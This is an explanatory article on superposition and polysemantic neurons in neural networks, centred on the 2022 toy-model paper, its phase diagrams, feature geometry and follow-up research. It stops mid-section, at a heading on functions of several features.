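# Superposition explainers and interpretability's turn to dictionary learning

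## Features, neurons and the problem of mixed meanings before 2022

In artificial neural networks, superposition means that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained network to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers proposed superposition to explain why many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. After a September 2022 paper demonstrated superposition in very small networks, much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to find the overlapping directions.

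### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with each new image or sentence.

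If a layer has only two neurons, and on a photograph of a dog beside a parked car the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 1, the layer's activation vector is (3, 1). This vector is a point in a plane, which is the layer's activation space. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and their activation spaces have one dimension for each, but the geometry works the same way. A direction in the space is a fixed mixture of neurons. To read the activation vector along a direction, one multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the products. The reading is 3 along the first neuron's axis, (1, 0), and about 2.8 along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71).

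A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents. In the photograph, "dog" might have the direction (1, 0) and "car" the direction (0, 1), so that the layer registers dog at strength 3 and car at strength 1. The linear representation hypothesis is that features in general correspond to directions, and that an activation vector h is roughly the sum of the directions w of the features present, each multiplied by its strength f: h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that only this final step of adding the features together is linear. Getting from pixels to "dog" is highly nonlinear, and the hypothesis concerns how the network stores the result. The familiar illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the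 one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

The definition of a feature is less settled than the algebra suggests. Olah (2022) considered several definitions in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Defining a feature as "any function of the input" includes arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat", while "a meaningful property that people can articulate" excludes features that people do not understand. Another definition is whatever a network would ideally give its own neuron if it had enough neurons, and Elhage and colleagues had a version of this in mind when they wrote. It suits a theory of superposition because a shortage of neurons is part of the definition, but it is hard to check in a real network because nobody can see the larger network that would have had enough.

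### Why the parts have to make sense one at a time

Olah's note also gives the clearest argument for why mixed meanings matter. Nobody can understand a network by going through its possible inputs, because the volume of the input space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A programmer reverse engineering a compiled program has the same problem and avoids it by reading the code, which is finite. But a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing until the programmer knows what x and y are, so the programmer must first divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one holds. In Olah's analogy, the weights are the instructions and the activations are the memory, so understanding the weights requires splitting the activations into parts that make sense separately.

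Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to try to interpret. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special, much as programmers tend to store data in bytes because processor instructions operate on bytes. Researchers call this a privileged basis. A word embedding has no privileged basis, because rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights would change the coordinates but not the network's behavior.

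Researchers in the 2010s disagreed about whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recount that Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions just as meaningful as neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues had found neurons interpretable more often than random directions. In their own experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They admitted they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

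The same article contains the example that later explanations kept returning to. Its method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts several images so that a chosen neuron fires more strongly, with an added term that pushes the images to differ from one another. For unit 55 in the mixed4e layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, the method produced images of cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) listed what excites this neuron as cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The synthetic images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and they found no subtle shape that these had in common.

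A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Olah and colleagues wanted to trace circuits, which are small groups of features and the weights that connect them, and polysemantic neurons quickly make this difficult. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually. The researchers hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features or to train networks that never mix meanings.

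### Polysemanticity without superposition

"Polysemantic" and "in superposition" mean different things, as a two-neuron layer can show. If the layer in the dog and car example can also output negative numbers, we can rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, so that "dog" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and "car" becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The photograph, with dog at 3 and car at 1, now gives the activation vector (1.4, 2.8). Either a dog or a car alone changes the output of both neurons. Anyone who examined only the second neuron would find that it fires for both dogs and cars, and would correctly call it polysemantic.

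Yet the two features do not interfere. Reading (1.4, 2.8) along the dog direction gives 0.71 × 1.4 + 0.71 × 2.8, or about 3, and reading it along the car direction gives about 1. The directions are still at right angles, so rotating the axes back restores the original arrangement without loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rotation to argue that a definition of superposition must refer to feature directions and not to neurons.

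A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so adding a third feature, say "tree", makes some overlap unavoidable. If the three directions are spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart, dog lies at (1, 0), car at (−0.5, 0.87) and tree at (−0.5, −0.87). A dog alone at strength 3 gives the vector (3, 0), and reading that along the car direction gives −1.5 although the picture contains no car. This false signal is called interference. Shi and colleagues work out when the arrangement is usable. With one feature present, a decoder that discards negative readings recovers the feature's strength exactly. With all three present at equal strength, the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the vector for an empty picture, so no decoder can tell the two apart. Packing features this way is therefore useful only if they are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Interference is much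 less of a problem in large layers than in a plane, because a space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions but a number of *nearly* perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with n.

In *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan (2024) complained that many researchers and grantmakers treated superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing, which sometimes led to muddled research proposals. Polysemanticity is something people observe, and superposition is one explanation of it. The observation is well supported. Chan knew of no serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models that had failed to find polysemantic ones. Chan also mentioned a test in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2. The descriptions captured more than half of the variation in only 5,203 of those neurons.

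Rotation is one of the post's alternatives to superposition. In another, a network multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural way for a single ReLU layer to do this is to approximate (x + y)² and (x − y)², whose difference is 4xy. Each neuron then depends on both inputs and looks mixed to anyone who expected an "x neuron" and a "y neuron", even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has enough neurons to represent them separately. Networks may also store features nonlinearly, or memorise data in a dense binary form that contains no sensible features. Chan had no demonstration of any of these in a real model and thought superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity people see.

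The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a layer 10,000 neurons wide represents ten features, some rotation will line them up with individual neurons. No rotation can do this for a million features, because there are more features than neurons. Chan criticized disentanglement, a branch of machine learning that tries to separate the factors behind a dataset, for nearly always assuming a small number of factors and so solving only the easier problem. The cat-and-car neuron could occur in either case, so it doesn't show which one a network is in.

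### Earlier versions of the idea

Neuroscientists had been arguing about shared codes for decades, and some of the disagreement came from using the same terms differently. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with sixteen items, made from four shapes and four colours. Giving each item its own neuron takes sixteen neurons, giving each shape and each colour its own neuron takes eight, and a binary code takes four. People have called both of the smaller codes "distributed", but only the binary code has fewer neurons than the eight features (four shapes and four colours) it represents.

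The mathematics that interpretability later borrowed comes from a model of vision. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) described an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small template images. A learning algorithm found the templates by minimising the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows when many weights are active at once. It learned 192 templates from 16 × 16 pixel patches of ten photographs of natural scenes. Most were localised, oriented edges of a particular scale, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Olshausen and Field had first run the method on artificial images built from known components, and it recovered the components even when they overlapped. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused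 on codes with more elements than the input has dimensions.

They treated the neurons as a sparse code that explained the image. As Elhage and colleagues note, interpretability researchers later reversed this and treated the neurons' activations as the dense signal in which to look for sparse features.

Compressed sensing offered a reason to think the search could succeed. Kutyniok (2012), in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, dates the field to two papers from 2006. The problem is to find x from y = Ax when y has fewer entries than x. Ordinarily, infinitely many answers fit, but if x is mostly zeros, one can look for the sparsest. Finding the sparsest answer is intractable in general, but minimising the sum of the absolute values of x's entries often gives the same result and needs only standard optimisation. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random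 Projections*, showed that the number of random measurements needs to exceed the number of nonzero entries only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the signal's length. In the form that Elhage and colleagues use, k active features out of n require on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. For ten active features out of a million, that is about 115, times a constant.

Compressed sensing applies only partly to neural networks. It assumes that the matrix A is known, but in a trained network A would be the list of feature directions, which researchers do not have. Finding both the directions and the strengths is called dictionary learning, or sparse coding, and Kutyniok remarked in 2012 that almost no convergence results existed for its algorithms. A network also has to recover its own features with a weighted sum and a ReLU, which is much less powerful than the optimisation used in the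 theorems.

Dictionary learning reached language through word embeddings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied what the single vector for a word like "tie" contains when the word can mean clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Under a simple statistical model of text, they proved that the vector is approximately an average of the vectors each sense would have as a separate word, weighted by each sense's share of the occurrences. They tested this by merging random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words. With 1,000 pairs in the GloVe embedding, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical directions), and with 30,000 pairs it fell to 0.77.

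Infinitely many sums give the same vector, so knowing that "tie" is a sum does not reveal its terms. Arora and colleagues therefore required all words to use a shared set of about 2,000 directions, or "discourse atoms", with only a few per word. The clothing sense of "tie" then has to use the same atom as "shoe" and "jacket". According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), the version with five atoms per word captured English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker. Researchers later used a very similar procedure on language models, but there the mixing has a different source. An embedding averages over every context in which a word occurs, so the vector for "tie" always contains all of its senses, whereas features inside a running network are active on some inputs and not others.

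*Zoom In* applied the word "superposition" to the neurons of a vision network. In layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them in again, which counts against the view that polysemantic neurons are just features that training failed to separate. Olah and colleagues proposed that the mixing saves neurons for other uses, and that later layers can still tell dogs and cars apart as long as the two rarely appear together. This was a good guess from one circuit, but spreading a feature over neurons with other jobs does not by itself establish that a layer holds more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew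 of no unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in a neural network before theirs.

### Distill and the case for explanation

*Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* both appeared in Distill, an online journal for clear and often interactive articles about machine learning. Olah and Carter explained the reasoning behind the journal in *Research Debt* (2017). Programmers speak of technical debt when they write code quickly and have to fix it later, and Olah and Carter thought that research fields build up a similar debt when they leave ideas half digested. They listed its forms as poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation, and the noise of too many papers. The list is reproduced on the distillation and pedagogy page of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

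Their argument is partly about readers' effort. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it, so small savings per reader add up. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, and saving each of them a second would save roughly 30 hours. They held too that a good explanation often transforms the idea it explains and can take as much understanding as the original discovery, so they wanted research communities to treat "distillation" as a research contribution with its own career path. But a vivid explanation also makes it easier to adopt an idea that turns out to be wrong, or right only in small models.

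Olah is the link between this programme and the superposition paper of 2022. He co-wrote *Research Debt*, was first author of *Zoom In*, and was corresponding author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, by then at the AI company Anthropic. Carter, who illustrated *Research Debt* and co-wrote *Zoom In*, was not an author of the 2022 paper. The paper still followed Distill's practices. It was a web article with code for reproducing some of its figures, and it included comments and replications from outside researchers, an idea taken from the Circuits articles and Distill's experiment with published discussion.

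## The toy model of September 2022

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so nobody can test for superposition by counting them. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial inputs from features they defined themselves. They then trained a small network with fewer dimensions than features and examined how it represented the features.

### The network and its data

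Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one per feature. With probability S, a feature is absent and its number is zero. Otherwise, its number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that a feature is present is therefore p = 1 − S. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much an error on that feature counts. The set-up assumes three things about real data: most features are rare, features outnumber neurons, and some features are more useful than others. For a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, a floppy ear matters more than most things in the picture.

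The network compresses the n numbers into m, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so h is a weighted sum of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis describes. Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) takes the dot product of h with each of those directions. The network then adds a bias b, one number per feature, and applies the ReLU.

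The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why the model uses W twice instead of giving the second step its own weights. If the directions were perpendicular and of length 1, reading along them would return every strength exactly, so for nearly perpendicular directions Wᵀ should be close to the best choice. Using Wᵀ also makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. For a feature that the network does not store, the bias can supply the feature's average value as a guess. For a stored feature, a negative bias can push small false readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

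Training adjusts W and b to make the importance-weighted squared error as small as possible:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. This linear version never gains by sharing dimensions. Adapting earlier work on linear networks, they wrote its loss as roughly

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the first sum shrinks as the network represents more features and the second grows as their directions overlap. Suppose there are two equally important features and one dimension. Storing only the first, W = [1, 0], gives a loss of 1. Storing the two as opposites, W = [1, −1], brings the first sum down to zero but raises the second to 2. For any weights [a, c] the total depends only on r = a² + c², and it equals 2 − 2r + r², which is never below 1. With many features of unequal importance, the linear network keeps the m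 most important and drops the rest, however sparse the data.

### Two features in one dimension

The ReLU changes the outcome because it discards negative readings. With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the single hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first feature has strength 0.8 and the second is absent, the readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU sets the −0.8, which is interference from the first feature, to 0, so both outputs are correct. Errors arise only when both features are present. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give h = 0.3 and outputs of 0.3 and 0, so each output is wrong by 0.5, the smaller of the two strengths.

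Both features are present with probability p². The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, and the error occurs twice, so the average loss from sharing is p²/3. The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other, p/2. The average loss is then the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4.

| Chance that a feature is present (p) | Loss from dropping one | Loss from storing both as opposites |
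|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Sharing a dimension produces less error than dropping a feature whenever p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. The difference is large for rare features, because a dropped feature causes error nearly every time it appears, while a shared dimension causes error only when both features appear together, and the chance of that is proportional to p².

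At p = 4/7 the better of the two solutions switches directly from [1, −1] to [1, 0]. The two loss curves cross there at different slopes (8/21 and 1/21), so the lowest available loss has a kink. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing, and confirmed that in their simplified calculation it is first-order, meaning that one solution replaces a separate one as the best.

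Their phase diagram also varies the second feature's importance, I, while holding the first feature's at 1. Dropping the second feature now gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. For I up to 1, sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). A second feature one tenth as important as the first is therefore represented only if p is below 0.16. If it is ten times as important, the threshold is again 0.16, but above it the first feature is dropped. The diagram has three regions, in which the second feature is missing, shares the dimension, or has it to itself, and they meet at I = 1 and p = 4/7. To test the calculation, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point of a grid, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The sharp boundaries also appeared in the trained networks.

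Two outside researchers found that the exact boundaries depend on details of the network. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without a bias. The best weights sometimes change smoothly, which explains a blurred patch where the three regions meet. McGrath also found a solution missing from the paper, in which both weights are near 0.71 and the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. Its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. A network without a bias cannot output the mean, so dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, and averaging is better when features are common. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported that replacing the ReLU with other activation functions gave quite different phase diagrams. The value 4/7 is therefore specific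 to the setup. The argument about collisions is more general, since it requires only rare features and some way to discard interference.

### Five arrows in a plane

In the paper's opening figure, Elhage and colleagues used arrows to show the directions of five features of unequal importance in a network with two hidden dimensions. When every feature is always present, the two most important ones lie at right angles and the other three have no arrow. At 80% sparsity (p = 0.2), four features have arrows, arranged in two opposite pairs, which is the one-dimensional solution used twice. At 90% sparsity, all five have arrows, which form a pentagon.

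The pentagon needs the bias as well as the ReLU. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the arrows have length 1 and one feature is present at full strength, its two neighbours get false readings of 0.31 and the two far arrows get −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings but not the positive ones. A negative bias can remove those, but it also lowers the true reading, so the arrows must be longer to compensate. Cancelling the false readings completely would take a bias of −0.45 and arrows of length 1.20, but a feature at half strength would then read 0.28 instead of 0.5. Training produces a smaller bias, which leaves some interference.

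Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, later gave part of this picture a mathematical basis. They derived an exact formula for the loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is present at a time. For two hidden dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, meaning that small changes to the weights do not change the loss to first order. With six features, a hexagon has a loss of about 0.048, lower than the loss of about 0.069 for a pentagon that leaves one feature out. Elhage and colleagues had noted that their models did not arrange six independent features in a hexagon, so the favoured shape seems to depend on how sparse the features are.

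The shapes also appear during training. In networks with many features, Elhage and colleagues saw the loss drop suddenly as features jumped from one arrangement to another. Chen and colleagues found the same drops, separated by plateaus, in two dimensions. The solution's estimated complexity rose at each drop, so training moved from simple arrangements with high loss to more complex ones with low loss.

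### Fractions of a dimension

Two dimensions might be a special case, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions over a range of sparsities. They counted the stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the columns of W, since a stored feature has a length near 1 and a missing one has a length near 0. Dividing 30 by this count gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature. As sparsity increased, this average had flat stretches at 1 and at 1/2, although they had expected a smooth curve. At 1/2, the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

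An average can hide differences between features, so they defined a dimensionality for each one:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents feature i. The denominator adds up the squared projections of all features, including i itself, onto feature i's direction, so it measures how crowded that direction is. A feature at right angles to all the others has Dᵢ = 1/1 = 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

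For the pentagon, the projections onto one arrow are 1 for the arrow itself, 0.309 for each of its two neighbours and −0.809 for each of the far two. Their squares are 1, 0.095 twice and 0.655 twice, which add up to 2.5, so the dimensionality is 1/2.5, or 2/5. Lengthening all five arrows equally doesn't change this, because the extra length cancels. Five features at 2/5 each add up to the plane's two dimensions, and the other shapes in the experiment pass the same check.

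| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they occupy | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

When Elhage and colleagues plotted every feature's dimensionality, the points clustered at these fractions. The 30-dimensional space had split into small subspaces at right angles to one another, each containing one of the shapes, so features in different subspaces did not interfere. A network using only opposite pairs would hold 60 features in its 30 dimensions, and one using only pentagons would hold 75, so either would leave out most of the 400.

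Many of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. They match because, when every stored feature has length 1 and there is no bias, the loss can be reduced only by reducing the overlap between directions, which amounts to spreading points over a sphere under an unusual kind of repulsion. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below. The triangle and the vertical pair lie at right angles, so they form separate compartments, in which the triangle's features have 2/3 of a dimension each and the pair's have 1/2. The bipyramid is therefore consistent with the absence of a cluster at 3/5, the value each feature would have if five features shared three dimensions equally.

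The paper offered no proof that the fractions should add up to the number of dimensions. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, checked this in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the sum came very close each time. They then proved that if the sum is exact, the features must divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces, and each group must form a tight frame. A tight frame is a set of vectors spread so evenly that their squared readings add up to the same total along every direction. For a pentagon of unit vectors, that total is 2.5. All the shapes in the table are tight frames, but many other sets of vectors are too, so the theorem narrows the possibilities without singling out the pentagon. At high sparsity, the sum fell slightly short and some features spread across several groups. Ivanov and colleagues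 confirmed the theorem's premise only in toy models.

### Features that differ or occur together

Equal, independent features are the easiest case to analyse and probably the least realistic. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each present 5% of the time, and changed how often one of them appeared. The other arrows gradually moved away from that feature's arrow as it became more common, and closer as it became rarer. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature lost its arrow.

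They also made some features always appear together and others never. Features that appear together interfere constantly, and training put them at right angles where there was room and side by side where there was not. Features that never appear together cannot interfere, and training put them opposite each other. In a network with two bundles of ten features and only ten dimensions, the features within each bundle were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. When pairs that appeared together were also common, the two features merged into a single direction for their sum, which is what a linear method would have found. Real features are surely related in all of these ways at once, and Elhage and colleagues said they were far from a full theory of such cases.

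None of the networks described so far has a privileged basis, so their hidden dimensions are not neurons in the usual sense. To connect superposition with polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU, on the hidden layer, and trained versions with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and the same network could contain both kinds of neuron. Elhage and colleagues noted a limitation of this model, which is that the hidden ReLU does not help rebuild the input, so if the hidden layer has a bias, training raises it until the ReLU has no effect. They then trained a network to compute absolute values, which it cannot do without the hidden ReLU.

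### What changes with thousands of features

The toy model cannot use all of the exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions in a large space. If each feature is present with probability p, adding features increases the number present at once, and so the interference. Elhage and colleagues calculated that for n features, with about n × p present at once, the compressed-sensing bound is on the order of n × p × log(1/p) dimensions. For a fixed p, the number of features that fit is therefore proportional to the number of dimensions. If p is one in a thousand, the formula allows about 145 features per dimension, up to a constant factor.

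Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found in *Emergent phases of superposition* that trained networks follow the same formula. They used 10,000 equally important features, with 50 present on average, and varied the width (the number of hidden dimensions). In narrow networks the features divided into two groups, one with arrows of similar length and one with almost no arrows, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. Widening the network moved more features into the first group until every feature had an arrow. The width at which this happened grew in proportion to the number of features present at once, multiplied by a logarithm, as in the compressed-sensing bound. Above that width, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

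Guo and colleagues also call this a phase transition, but a continuous one, because the fraction of features with arrows rises gradually to 1. This is consistent with the abrupt change in the two-feature case, since each feature in a narrow network still either has an arrow or doesn't, and only the overall count changes smoothly. Their theory differs more in its geometry, which has no pentagons or antiprisms. It treats the interference on each feature as random noise, the sum of many small overlaps between nearly random directions, and this is enough to reproduce the main trends in the measured losses. The regular shapes may therefore matter mainly when there are few features and few dimensions, and the statistical picture may be the better guide to large networks.

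The network's formula can also be studied without training. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) asked when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) correctly identifies which features are present, if each feature is simply on or off. With n features in d dimensions, and directions spread evenly enough, it succeeds with high probability on random combinations of up to about d/log n features. The limit falls to about √d if it must succeed on every combination. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, and ignoring constants, these limits are roughly 700 and 100 features at once. The proofs need a small negative bias and directions that overlap little, both of which training had produced in the experiments.

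### Why the figures persuaded people

Much of the paper's appeal came from how much readers could check for themselves. A network with two hidden dimensions can be drawn exactly, whereas a picture of a real layer has to flatten thousands of dimensions into two. The features are known, so nobody has to argue about what a direction represents. The phase diagram compares a prediction with an experiment, and someone with school calculus can check the simplest case by hand.

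The results were also easy to reproduce. Elhage and colleagues released one notebook (a web page of runnable code) for some of the main diagrams and another for the theoretical phase diagrams. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research had already repeated core experiments with their own code, working from an early draft. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI wrote that the results had been "surprisingly easy to replicate" and called the models simple and elegant. These commenters had discussed the work with Elhage and colleagues before publication, so they were not a random sample of readers, but independent code from several groups makes a bug an unlikely explanation for the toy model's behavior. The replications do not show that a language model behaves the same way.

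The figures also show cleaner results than a typical training run would give. In two dimensions, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training) often got stuck in a worse arrangement. For the varied pentagon, Elhage and colleagues fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For the small networks with a hidden ReLU, they trained 1,000 and showed the best. Choosing the best run is reasonable when the aim is to find the optimal solution, but large networks get trained once and aren't guaranteed to reach it.

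### How sure the authors were

Elhage and colleagues were more confident in some of their results than in others. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They said only that the link with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a large error, would "perhaps" carry over. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker can slightly change many other features, whose interference adds up. But the researchers knew of good explanations for adversarial examples that do not involve superposition, and were reluctant to guess how much of the real phenomenon superposition explains.

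They were much less certain about the geometry and the jumps during training. The shapes seemed to them "too elegant to be true", with a good chance of being at least partly a quirk of the toy model. They studied them anyway because, if anything similar held in real models, it would greatly help in understanding those models. A later note by two of the authors, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, gave another reason for caution. The shapes were more or less clean depending on how many features were competing for space, and longer training also seemed to make them cleaner.

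Elhage and colleagues were confident in superposition because it agreed with what people had already seen in real networks. Polysemantic neurons exist, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones. In InceptionV1 they become more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer, and in language models the first-layer neurons that could separate the meanings of a word are often extremely polysemantic. This support is limited, because all of these facts were known before the toy model existed and some of them have other explanations, such as the rotated features and multiplication circuits that Chan later described. The InceptionV1 pattern is the strongest evidence, since the toy model specifically links the mixing of features to their rarity, but nobody had measured how rare the features in those layers were. Elhage and colleagues listed that measurement among their open questions,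 along with how realistic the toy models were and how anyone could tell, and direct tests in real models came later.

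## The idea that a small network imitates a larger sparse one

Elhage and colleagues interpreted the input list x in their toy model as the activations of an imaginary larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, and the hidden layer as a projection of that network into fewer dimensions. They hypothesized that ordinary trained networks are also "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would have the same features and do the same job without interference, and the trained network would be a compressed, slightly faulty copy of it. Popular essays later repeated this interpretation many times.

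If a small network does imitate a larger sparse one, interpreting it means recovering the larger network. Anyone who knew all the feature directions could use compressed sensing to "unfold" the observed activations into those of the larger network, so Elhage and colleagues called any method of listing every feature a "solution to superposition". They wanted such a list for safety, because someone who wants to argue that a model will never deceive its users needs something like a complete list of its features to check that none related to deception takes part in the circuits that matter. They expected the list to be long, since language models know about people as rarely mentioned as several who wrote the paper, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

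The hypothesis claims that a small network both stores the features of a larger sparse network and computes with them, and these two claims need separate evidence. The networks in the previous section mostly support the claim about storage, since they compress a list of features and then return the same list. A layer that stores "the first name is Michael" and "the surname is Jordan" still has to combine them nonlinearly to produce "basketball player". If the layer computes more such functions than it has neurons, the functions have to share ReLUs, which researchers call computation in superposition.

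### Absolute values with too few neurons

The absolute-value experiment was the 2022 paper's evidence for computation. Features now range from −1 to 1, and the network must output |x| for each of them:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution uses two neurons per feature, one for each sign. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. Elhage and colleagues then trained a network with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features separately. Once features were rare enough, neurons began to mix them, as in the earlier networks with a hidden ReLU, and the network then represented more features than it had neurons.

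Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and a few secondary ones with smaller weights. Such a neuron seems to represent a single feature if you check only its strongest activations, and researchers had already noticed such neurons in language models. The experiment is less impressive than "100 functions in 40 neurons" suggests, because each feature counted 0.8 times as much as the one before it. The twentieth had about 1.4% of the first one's importance, and the last ones had almost none. Elhage and colleagues also could not use the loss to measure how much extra computation sharing neurons provided, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

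*Toy Models of Superposition* works out how one lightly superposed network shared its neurons. Suppose one neuron has to handle positive values of feature a and negative values of feature b. With input weights [1, −1] and output weights [1, 1], either feature causes a full-strength false reading of the other. The trained network instead used input weights such as [2, −½] and output weights such as [½, 2], a pattern the paper calls asymmetric superposition.

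| Input | Correct outputs (a, b) | Equal weights | Asymmetric weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6, b absent | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| b = −0.6, a absent | 0, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.15, 0.6 |

The asymmetric version makes one false reading small and the other huge. A second neuron, which fires when a is positive, cancels the huge one by subtracting heavily from b's output. If it subtracts too much, the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. The remaining errors are the small leak of 0.15 and some mistakes in the rare cases when both features are present. A few other weights did not fit this account, and Elhage and colleagues thought they acted as small conditional biases.

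### Functions of several features

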